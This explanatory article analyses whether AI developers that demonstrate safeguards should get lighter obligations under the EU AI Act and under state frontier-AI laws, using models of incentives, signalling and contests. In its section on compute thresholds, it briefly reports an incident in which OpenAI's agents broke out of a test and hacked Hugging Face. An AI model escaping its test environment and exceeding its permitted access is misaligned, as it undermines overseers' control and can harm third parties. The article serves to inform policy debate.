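# Should AI developers who demonstrate safeguards face lighter regulation? The incentive argument and its critics

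## What would it mean to reward safeguards with lighter obligations?

Mitigation credit is any reduction in an AI developer's obligations, scrutiny or legal exposure that the developer earns by showing that its safeguards work. Obligations are legal requirements, such as assessing risks, undergoing an audit, reporting incidents or publishing a safety framework. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm from a model without necessarily reducing what the model can do. Examples include filters that block requests for help with a weapon, account monitoring and checks on who gets access.

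Rewarding safeguards with lighter obligations can mean quite different things in practice. Developers' obligations come from several laws, and there are several ways to lighten them, some worth far more than others.

### How a threshold turns into obligations

These laws sort developers by a threshold, which is usually set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Crossing the threshold puts the model or its developer in a legal category, called a designation, that determines which extra obligations apply.

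The EU's AI Act has two tiers for "general-purpose" models, which can handle a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of every provider: keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in the upper tier, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

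Designation adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Most leading developers meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance another way.

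Three American states set the compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and add a test of developer size. California's SB 53 came first. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model above the threshold, and a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also write, publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency reports, and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures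 more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control.

The developer chooses what goes into its framework, but the choice then binds it, and breaking its own framework can cost it up to $1 million per violation. (The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.)

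New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, identifies New York's main departures as faster incident reports and an ownership statement that large developers must file and renew every two years. Illinois went further, and as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, SB 315 is the first American law to make large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The table combines the law firm's comparison of the states with the EU rules.

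| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
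| Outside checks | External evaluation under the Code, with an exception | No mandatory audit | No mandatory audit | Annual compliance audit |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in operation, and the Illinois audit is more than a year away. Congress may also displace all three. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override them and create a federal duty of care.

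### What a model can do, and the risk that is left

A compute threshold is a crude but practical stand-in for what a model can do. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and some of the factors it must consider show what legislators wanted from a threshold: a developer should be able to determine before training whether the law will cover it, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it. Compute meets these criteria fairly well, but safeguard strength meets them poorly, because developers often build filters after the model exists and outsiders can't judge the quality of those filters from hardware spending.

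Although convenient, the compute threshold does not measure safeguards. Two developers could have identical models, each able to give expert help with a biological weapon, but only one might have filters, which stop 990 of every 1,000 attempts to get that help. If each successful attempt is equally dangerous, the remaining risk is a hundred times greater for the developer without filters, even though both models used the same amount of compute. Safety work can even move a developer closer to the threshold. The total in SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests adds slightly to the compute that brings its developer under the law.

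Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry the law creates a "regulatory cliff", which could tempt companies to stop just short of 10^26 operations or structure their business to stay under the revenue threshold. A developer can therefore escape a whole set of duties by slightly reducing its compute, while even a large improvement in its safeguards removes none of them.

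The laws do address safeguards once a developer crosses the threshold. SB 53 makes a large developer describe how it identifies dangerous capabilities and, separately, how it applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate. The EU requires mitigation outright. But in both places safeguards are a way of meeting an obligation, part of the minimum standard for every covered developer. Credit would go further by treating good safeguards as a reason for fewer or lighter obligations. The California legislature came close to this idea in SB 53's preamble, which refers to aligning incentives and to policy that can "recognize leading safety practices", but the operative sections do not reduce any duties in return for such practices.

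### Five forms of credit

Pennick, a hypothetical developer, had revenue of $700 million last year and has just trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. That is 10% above the American threshold and 11 times the European one. Pennick has spent heavily on misuse filters, which in its own tests stop nearly every attempt to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. What could a government offer Pennick in return for these safeguards?

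**A lower designation** would be the most generous reward. The regulator would grant it before release if test results showed that the filters hold up against people trying to beat them. In the EU, Pennick would shed the four systemic-risk duties and keep only the documentation, copyright and training-data duties that apply to every general-purpose model. In California, if it no longer counted as "large", it would still have to produce a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but it would not need a framework or have to send quarterly summaries, and the penalty clause would not apply to it. Pennick would have much less compliance work, but the authorities would also know much less. The EU's duty to report serious incidents, for example, would lapse, although those reports are one way for the Commission to learn that the filters had stopped working.

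No developer can get lighter obligations today by demonstrating safeguards. The state laws assign their categories by compute and revenue alone. The EU lets a provider contest its designation, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for doing so.

**Fewer obligations within the same designation** is a more modest trade. Pennick stays in the upper tier but is excused from a particular duty. In a small example from the EU's Code, signatories should normally bring in independent outside evaluators for a new model, but Kodama and Chen point out that the Code exempts a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". The developer makes the case for this before release by comparing models. Pennick could use the exemption for a later model. Since the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model, skipping them might bring a launch forward by up to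 four working weeks, as well as saving the fee.

Giving developers credit for safeguards is different from accepting one set of duties in place of another. California, for instance, can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would treat a developer that has a safety protocol as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or entered into a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Such rules save a developer from doing similar work twice, whether or not its safeguards are better than anyone else's.

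**Lighter inspection** leaves every duty in place, but the regulator checks compliance less closely. In the EU, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, decides how closely to check. According to the Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, developers that have not signed the Code may face more requests for information and for access to test their models, throughout a model's life. The stated reason is that the Office understands less about how they comply. Signing can therefore reduce scrutiny both before and after release. It is hard to say by how much, because the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool for everyone and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

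For Pennick, this would mean fewer letters to answer and fewer engineers needed to answer them. But Pennick would get this relief for signing the Code and explaining itself in the Code's terms, so a signatory with mediocre filters would get much the same, at least until the Office looked closely.

**Smaller fines** come later still, after a breach. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code of practice when setting a fine. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists potentially lower fines as a benefit of signing the code. Here too the evidence is a commitment, though by this stage the Commission can also see how the developer behaved. Pennick's maximum fine would be about $21 million, so halving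 it could save the company more than $10 million. In California the same discount on a single violation would save at most $500,000. The discount also gives no incentive to a developer that never expects to be fined.

**Liability protection**, unlike the other forms of credit, affects private lawsuits. If somebody got past Pennick's filters and used the model to cause serious harm, the victims might sue for negligence. Under a full safe harbour, Pennick would defeat the claims the rule covers if it had met the stated conditions. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would begin by assuming that Pennick had taken due care, and the victims would have to produce evidence that it had not. A legislature has to write such a rule, and a court has to apply it. A public agency or a private certifier could attest that the developer met the conditions. California's SB 813, a bill to protect developers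 that held a certificate, uses private certifiers, which American proposals call independent verification organisations, or IVOs. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) mentions a federal draft that would license IVOs to carry out audits, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

A developer would typically earn this protection before release and use it only after something went wrong. For Pennick, it could be worth more than all the rest. The damage from one incident at the state laws' $1 billion threshold would exceed its yearly revenue, and damages in a lawsuit, unlike regulatory fines, are not capped. SB 53 offers no such protection. Its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies.

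A regulator that lowers a designation before release has to rely on tests and predictions, whereas one that reduces a fine afterwards can look at what happened. Existing European concessions mostly reward a promise to follow the Code, which is much easier to verify than whether a filter works.

### The dispute in outline

Supporters of lighter obligations for developers with safeguards argue that the policy would give developers a commercial reason to invest in better ones. They also argue that it would base obligations on the risk that remains after safeguards, rather than on the amount of computation used to train a model. Finally, they argue that a developer that has already dealt with a danger should not have to pay for procedures that make nobody safer.

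Critics answer that rewarding safety also rewards companies for appearing safe, which encourages safety-washing, in which a company presents its product as safer than it is. They doubt that a regulator can verify claims about safeguards, because a weak filter may look like a strong one until someone gets past it. Where private certifiers do the checking, critics expect them to compete for developers' business by requiring less of them.

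## Why would lighter obligations lead developers to invest more in safeguards?

Developers already have some commercial reason to invest in safeguards, because customers avoid a model that gets them sued or embarrassed. Supporters of rewarding safeguards with lighter obligations think this reason is too weak, and economic theory gives them some support. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies one AI model to several competing firms, which build products on it and bear the losses when it fails. The supplier's safety work helps all of those firms, but it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates with them. It may therefore spend less on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. Industry profit also excludes most of the harm to outsiders, such as the victims of an attack planned with the model's help.

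Lighter obligations would reward developers for safeguards that largely benefit other people. Whether developers invest more depends on how that reward compares with the cost of the safeguards.

### The upgrade condition

Take a developer whose safeguards fall short of the standard for credit. Let V be what the credit would be worth to it each year, counting the compliance work it would avoid, any earlier launch, and any reduction in the fines or damages it expects to pay. Let c be the extra yearly cost of reaching the standard, minus whatever better safeguards would earn from customers anyway. A developer that upgrades gains V and loses c, so it upgrades when

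V > c.

This condition does not depend on how dangerous the model is, so a developer whose upgrade would prevent a catastrophe has no more reason to act than one whose upgrade would prevent a minor problem, unless the government offers the first developer a larger credit.

A developer far below the standard has a large c and makes no improvement, not even a partial one, because getting halfway to the standard earns nothing. A developer that already meets the standard has a c of zero and collects windfall credit, which is credit for safeguards it would have had anyway. No developer gains by exceeding the standard, because V stays the same however good the safeguards become.

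*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) considers a regulator that allows the release of any model that meets a fixed level of compliance. It proves that every company that takes part spends exactly enough to reach that level, and that companies stay out if compliance costs more than a release is worth to them.

The form of credit developers receive for safeguards matters a lot, because liability protection could pay for a great deal of safety engineering, while a discount on a California fine would pay for very little.

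### Four firms and a $20 million credit

Suppose credit is worth $20 million a year to each of four hypothetical firms, which differ only in how much they would have to spend each year to qualify.

| Firm | Yearly cost of qualifying | Gain from qualifying | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 million | $12 million | Upgrades |
| B | $15 million | $5 million | Upgrades |
| C | $35 million | −$15 million | Stays as it is |
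| D | Nothing | $20 million | Collects windfall credit |

Suppose also that each upgrade averts $50 million of expected harm a year, and that each relaxation of obligations adds $15 million, because the regulator learns less about what is going wrong. The upgrades by A and B avert $100 million. But A, B and D all get lighter obligations, which adds $45 million of harm. The net gain is

2 × 50 − 3 × 15 = $55 million a year.

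This figure includes only harm. It leaves out the $23 million that A and B together spend on upgrades and the $60 million that the three credits are worth to the firms that receive them. How much of that $60 million society saves depends on the form of credit. If staff no longer write reports that nobody needed, society saves their time. But if a firm no longer pays damages to people it has injured, the loss only moves from the firm to the victims.

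The $55 million also depends on several generous assumptions, including that A and B upgrade because of the credit and that few firms resemble D. If A's customers were about to demand the same safeguards anyway, A's credit would be a windfall like D's, and the net gain would drop to 50 − 45 = $5 million. Each additional firm that already qualifies adds $15 million in harm and brings no improvement, so with five such firms instead of one, the programme would do more harm than good. This is a serious worry for frontier AI, where the developers most likely to qualify on the first day are those that have already invested most in safeguards.

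The calculation also assumes that the regulator never makes a mistake. Suppose it approves 90% of firms with good safeguards and 30% of firms without them, and that applying is free. Upgrading now raises a firm's chance of credit by only 60 percentage points, which is worth $12 million. A still upgrades, but B does not, because it would rather save $15 million and accept a 30% chance of credit. The expected number of credits is 2.4, and the net gain is 50 − 2.4 × 15 = $14 million. Errors therefore give lighter obligations to some firms with weak safeguards and reduce the reward for building strong ones. Faked safeguards would make both effects worse.

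A government could try to recruit C by offering a more valuable credit, but that usually means giving up more oversight. The results below assume that the added harm grows in proportion to the credit's value, at 75 cents per dollar, as in the original example.

| Value of credit | Firms that upgrade | Harm averted | Harm added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | A | $50 million | $13.5 million | $36.5 million |
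| $16 million | A, B | $100 million | $36 million | $64 million |
| $20 million | A, B | $100 million | $45 million | $55 million |
| $36 million | A, B, C | $150 million | $108 million | $42 million |

In this example, raising the credit enough to persuade C to invest in safeguards makes the overall result worse, because every other firm also gets the larger credit. The best credit is just large enough to persuade B. But the government does not know the firms' costs, and a firm lobbying for credit has every reason to claim that only a large one would change its behaviour.

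If C's $35 million were a one-off expense, C would recover it in less than two years and would upgrade after all, if it trusted the credit to last. It might doubt that, because Congress is considering drafts that would suspend or override the state laws.

### Credit as a signal

Credit could be useful even when it doesn't change any firm's safeguards, by revealing which firms are careful. D's windfall would then have a benefit, because the regulator could move inspectors from D to C.

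This argument comes from the economics of hiring. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) describes a market in which workers differ in ability, but an employer cannot see the differences when hiring or even soon afterwards. Spence had already offered a solution in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In a simple example, able workers produce 2 units of value and less able ones produce 1, and a year of education costs an able worker half a unit and a less able worker a whole unit. An employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. The education raises a worker's wage by 1 but costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5, so only the able worker chooses to get it. The employer can then tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing.

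The example works because the signal costs the able worker less. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives the general condition that the reward must lie between the better type's cost and the worse type's cost. For AI developers, credit separates careful from careless firms only if safeguards cost careful firms less and the credit's value falls between the two costs.

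Good safeguards plausibly cost careful firms less. A company that has logged misuse attempts for years and employs people who know how to attack its own models can improve a filter more cheaply than one starting from nothing. But costs also differ for reasons unrelated to care. C might face a $35 million bill because it is careless, or because its model is more capable and harder to protect.

Signalling also conflicts with the upgrade condition. A government that wants more investment has a reason to raise the credit until C upgrades. All four firms then hold the credit, so the regulator can no longer use it to tell them apart. This hardly matters if C has really improved, but if C has found a cheaper way to appear improved, the regulator has lost both the information and the oversight.

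Developers can imitate good safeguards most easily when the evidence consists of documents. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) considers a weaker candidate who can use AI to produce polished work with less effort than a stronger candidate needs to produce it by hand. Polish is then a poor guide to quality. The stronger candidate can stand out with less effort by using evidence that AI can't easily replace, and relies on as much of it as is available. A safety framework or a written argument that a model is safe seems similar to the polished work, and a language model can draft either in an afternoon.

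Outside certification may help. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models an online market in which sellers can either grade themselves, at the risk of their reputation, or pay for a third party's certificate. When the reward for a good grade is large enough, self-grading no longer fully separates good sellers from bad ones, because some bad sellers find the reward worth the risk. Third-party certification can still separate them, but this result rests on the assumption that bad sellers cannot get a certificate, which critics of AI certification doubt.

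Protecting certified developers from liability can also make the certificate less informative. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) analyses certificates for companies that promise to keep people capable of stepping in when an AI system fails. A promise to pay for damage costs a competent company less because it causes damage less often. But the company gets this saving only if it pays the damages itself, or if someone who has examined its work charges it for them. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. The risk of lawsuits helps make poor safeguards expensive, so a certificate that removes this risk also removes part of the cost difference between good and poor safeguards that made it informative. A full safe harbour would remove more of that difference than a rebuttable presumption, which victims can still overcome with evidence.

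*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows how a regulator can create a suitable cost difference where none exists, by charging an entry fee and tying the reward to test results. Applied to the credit, the simplest version would have a firm pay $5 million to apply and receive $20 million if it passes a test. A firm with a one-in-four chance of passing would break even on average. If careless firms pass less often than that and careful firms pass more often, careless firms can expect to lose money by applying, so they stay away.

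In general, a careless firm's chance of passing must not exceed the fee divided by the reward. If the reward were worth $100 million and the fee remained $5 million, the test could pass careless firms at most 5% of the time. A regulator that offers liability protection worth hundreds of millions of dollars would need either a very accurate test or a very large fee.

Singh and colleagues also prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Ordinary checklists usually break this condition. Suppose a developer must block at least 90% of requests for help with biological weapons and at least 90% of those for help with cyberattacks to earn credit. One of its models blocks 100% of the biological requests and 84% of the cyber ones, and another has the reverse rates. Both models fail, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random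 blocks 92% of each kind and passes. Neither model has improved, and an attacker who tries several times will soon reach the one that is weaker against that kind of request.

In a simulation, Singh and colleagues had a provider mix three prohibited patterns of behaviour in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted a licence, whereas one that tested against all possible mixtures did not. However, the stricter test can also turn away some firms that do comply. Regulators could instead replace the checklist with a single weighted average, which makes the scheme workable, but a strong result in one area can then hide a weak one in another.

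### How a weak standard can lower safety

Every firm in the four-firm example acts alone, but most AI products pass through at least two companies, and a rule for one can change what the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a regulator and two firms. A generalist creates a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

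The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist brings the technology up to some level of safety, and finally the specialist raises it further or leaves it unchanged. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its own contribution, so contributing twice as much costs four times as much.

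In the simplest case, one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, a contribution of x costs x², and the firms share revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, which gives the product a safety level of 0.50 and each firm a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator sets a minimum safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds, and applies it only to the specialist. The generalist can then contribute nothing, because the law obliges the specialist to supply the full 0.49. The specialist earns 0.245 and spends 0.240, which is just enough to keep it in business. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245 and the product's safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit. The generalist then still contributes 0.245 but takes 88% of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and safety again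 ends at 0.49.

A loss of 0.01 is tiny, but other minimums reduce safety more. If the firms split revenue equally, the paper's formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to exactly that minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist does better by carrying on as before. Above 0.50, the rule works as intended until it becomes so strict that the firms give up. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs take this quadratic form, some range of minimums backfires for every split that gives both firms a share. In their simulations, the range is wider when the generalist takes more of the revenue.

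A stronger rule that covers both firms can leave everyone better off. If the regulator requires the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1.0, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The firms could not have achieved this without a rule that let each rely on the other. Once the generalist had contributed 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75 than by keeping its promise to reach 1.0, leaving the generalist with a profit of only 0.125. The generalist would have foreseen this and not contributed 0.5.

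Credit for safeguards could excuse the wrong company. If a general-purpose developer could earn an exemption from its safety duties while the firms that build on its models kept theirs, the result would resemble the arrangement that backfires. The risk would be greatest if the developer had to demonstrate its safeguards only once and could cut back afterwards. Credit that reduces paperwork but keeps the minimum standard for both the developer and those firms would avoid the problem.

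Backfiring may also be less common than Laufer and colleagues suggest. In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum below what the firms would do anyway changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces total safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and lack of competition between specialists. The order of events probably matters too, because the generalist in the earlier model fixes its share before investing, while Tsoy's supplier negotiates its fees afterward and would have a worse product to bargain with if it cut back.

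Tsoy's result also assumes perfect enforcement, and it covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not the catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws mainly address. Neither model has been fitted to real companies. Together they suggest that a weak standard can reduce safety where one firm can pass the work to another, and a legislature should check for this before it lightens anyone's duties.

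### Rewarding more than the minimum

Even a well-placed standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. This is a particular weakness for AI, since a filter that is adequate this year may fail against next year's attacks. Bornstein and colleagues propose making developers compete, so that they have a reason to do more than the standard requires.

In the proposed scheme, the regulator announces a minimum level of compliance and a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Developers decide how much to spend on compliance and submit their models. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum and allows the rest to be released. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the premium to the more compliant model in each pair. Economists call this an all-pay auction because every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins, just as developers here can't recover what they spent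 on safety training if a rival does better.

A developer now has a reason to spend more than the minimum, because each extra dollar improves its chance of beating an unknown rival. How much more depends on what the premium is worth to it and to the others. If v is the value of the premium to one developer, and f(z) describes how common each value z is among its rivals, its best extra spending is

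∫₀ᵛ z f(z) dz.

Suppose developers value the premium at amounts spread evenly between zero and $20 million. The formula then reduces to v²/40, where v is the premium's value to a developer in millions of dollars. A developer that values the premium at $10 million spends an extra $2.5 million, and one that values it at $20 million spends an extra $10 million. The average is about $3.3 million. Developers that care little about the premium stay close to the minimum. Most of the extra effort therefore comes from those that want lighter obligations most, who may or may not be those with the most dangerous models.

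In simulations, Bornstein and colleagues found that the contest raised spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a flat minimum. These figures depend on assumed distributions of what a release is worth to each company, so they illustrate the theory and do not predict how real developers would behave. The comparison is also somewhat lopsided because companies receive no premium under the flat minimum, so part of the gain in participation comes from the contest paying them more.

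If the premium were lighter obligations instead of a tax credit, awarding it by contest would create a problem. Half of the developers above the minimum would win however good the field was, so the better half would escape some oversight even in a year when everyone's filters were mediocre, and the other half would get nothing even in a year when everyone's were excellent. Random pairing adds to the unfairness, because the second-best developer loses if it is paired with the best. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times, or awarding the premium by rank, so that the developer in the middle receives half of it.

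If developers are graded against fixed levels, their grades don't depend on how their rivals perform. Bornstein and colleagues describe splitting a pass into low, medium and high, and the regulator could give a larger credit for each higher grade. A developer would then move up a grade when the additional credit exceeded the additional cost. If a higher grade cost D $6 million and brought a further $10 million of credit, D would improve instead of just collecting its windfall. However, developers will tend to settle just above the threshold for a grade. Adding more grades would narrow the gaps between thresholds, but it would also require the regulator to measure finer differences.

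Measurement is the most demanding part of these schemes. A regulator with a single pass mark needs to be accurate mainly near that mark, while one that runs a contest or assigns many grades needs to be accurate across the whole range. If one filter stops 990 of every 1,000 dangerous requests and another stops 995, the second lets through half as many. But if the regulator tests each filter on 1,000 requests, the weaker one will look as good as the stronger one, or better, about one time in eight by chance. Testing each on 10,000 requests would nearly always rank them correctly. If the regulator cannot afford that many, developers will learn that an expensive improvement may not affect their result, and they will stop paying for it.

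More test requests help only if they resemble the attacks people will actually attempt. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the developer and the regulator draw their test data from the same source. They leave the design of a realistic evaluation to future work, suggesting access to the model, audits and the threat of legal action. They also assume that more compliance always costs more. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, where a measure of unfairness fell steadily from about 22.6 to 9.4 as they raised the share of training images from an underrepresented racial group from 5% to 50%. Those classifiers are very different from a filter against bioweapons requests, where a developer might spend heavily on a method that fails or find a cheap one that works.

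Finally, a contest needs a single score, because the regulator has to decide which of two models did better. Bornstein and colleagues give the example of the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, averages experts' assessments across several areas, including resistance to attack, preparation for extreme risks, user privacy and watermarking. An average would let a developer with a weak misuse filter outrank a safer rival by protecting privacy better. The regulator could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each dangerous area, but it would then be using a checklist again, which is open to the mixing trick that Singh and colleagues describe.

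## Would obligations follow risk more closely, and spare careful developers, if safeguards counted?

Crediting safeguards might be worthwhile even if it didn't lead developers to spend more on them. Supporters argue that it would also correct two faults in the present laws, which base a developer's duties on the size of its model instead of the danger the model poses, and make careful developers pay for procedures that protect nobody.

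### What compute misses

In 2024, California's governor objected to regulating by size when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) contrasted a threshold based on cost and computation with an approach that would "evaluate the system's actual risks". He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring where a model was used and applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

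Neither objection supports giving developers credit for safeguards. If a small model is dangerous, its developer needs more obligations, however well larger rivals safeguard their models. The objection about use comes closer, because checking who the customers are is a safeguard that can keep a model out of dangerous settings. But Newsom did not suggest excusing developers that make such checks. He wrote in the same message that developers must adopt safety protocols, and a year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on compute.

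His worry about smaller models looks better founded now than it did then. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and concludes that a law relying on 10^26 alone can miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects to be affected more than most of its rivals.

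SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. In a LessWrong discussion of the figures, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26, and one such model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer. But the law's model-specific duties don't apply to models below the threshold. McCandlish gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says SB 53 didn't cover the incident because the law relies on the compute threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That could refer to the amount of harm rather than the amount of compute.

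This is good evidence that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, but not that obligations should fall when a developer adds a filter. Anthropic's remedy would extend the law to more models, whether or not they have safeguards. In Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complains that compute can lead regulators to label harmless systems as risky, which sounds more like a case for relief. But if a system is harmless because it can't do much, its developer can show that by measuring its capabilities, without referring to safeguards.

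### How a developer can contest its designation in the EU

The EU already lets a developer argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute before a large training run, so this duty can arise before the model exists. When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue under Article 52 of the AI Act that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics".

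The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but put the burden of proof on the developer. The Commission wants benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It strongly advises developers to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters, the selection of training data, and the tools the model will use. The arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model is among the most advanced, and the Commission takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

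A developer can't aim for a fixed score, because the legal test is whether the model matches the most advanced ones at the time. Capabilities that meet that test in 2025 may not meet it in 2027.

A developer that instead concedes its model is highly capable cannot win exclusion by arguing that its safeguards remove the danger. The Commission says that "mitigations already or planned to be implemented are not suitable grounds" for exclusion, because "the model still poses systemic risks which must continuously be assessed and mitigated". The developer may count the same safeguards only towards its duty to mitigate those risks.

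Pennick, the hypothetical developer with excellent misuse filters, would therefore have a weak case. Its filters would not help, and its compute, at 11 times the threshold, would count against any claim that the model was ordinary. Its duties would also continue while the Commission considered its arguments. If the Commission planned to refuse, Pennick would see a draft of the decision and could respond. If the Commission agreed, the extra duties would end when it told Pennick, but Pennick would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially.

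A separate procedure applies when the Commission has placed a model in the upper tier by its own decision. The developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must offer new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

Some safety work is hard to classify as either a mitigation or a change in capability. Removing virology papers from the training data reduces the model's knowledge of virology, while a filter that blocks virology questions leaves that knowledge in place. The Commission lists data curation among the relevant evidence, but removing the papers probably wouldn't earn a developer relief, because the model could still match the most advanced models at nearly everything else.

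A court could disagree with the Commission, whose guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a developer could argue there that being trained to refuse dangerous requests is one of a model's "specific characteristics". The Commission's reading seems better, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model that refuses to use those capabilities still has them.

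### The case for designating by capability

A practical reason to ignore safeguards when designating developers is that regulators can hardly judge those safeguards without the monitoring that designation brings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, argues that verifying their safety claims takes deep, secure access to information they do not publish. Regulators get much of their access through the obligations that a lower designation would remove.

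*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies are trusted to design their own risk management and public bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim about it. Lowering a developer's designation in return for safeguards would keep that trust but give up much of the verification.

Capability is also steadier than the risk left after safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 990 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, then somebody publishes a way around it and it stops only 900. Ten times as many requests now get through, although the model has not changed. A developer given a lower designation because of the filter would then have too few obligations, and perhaps nobody would know.

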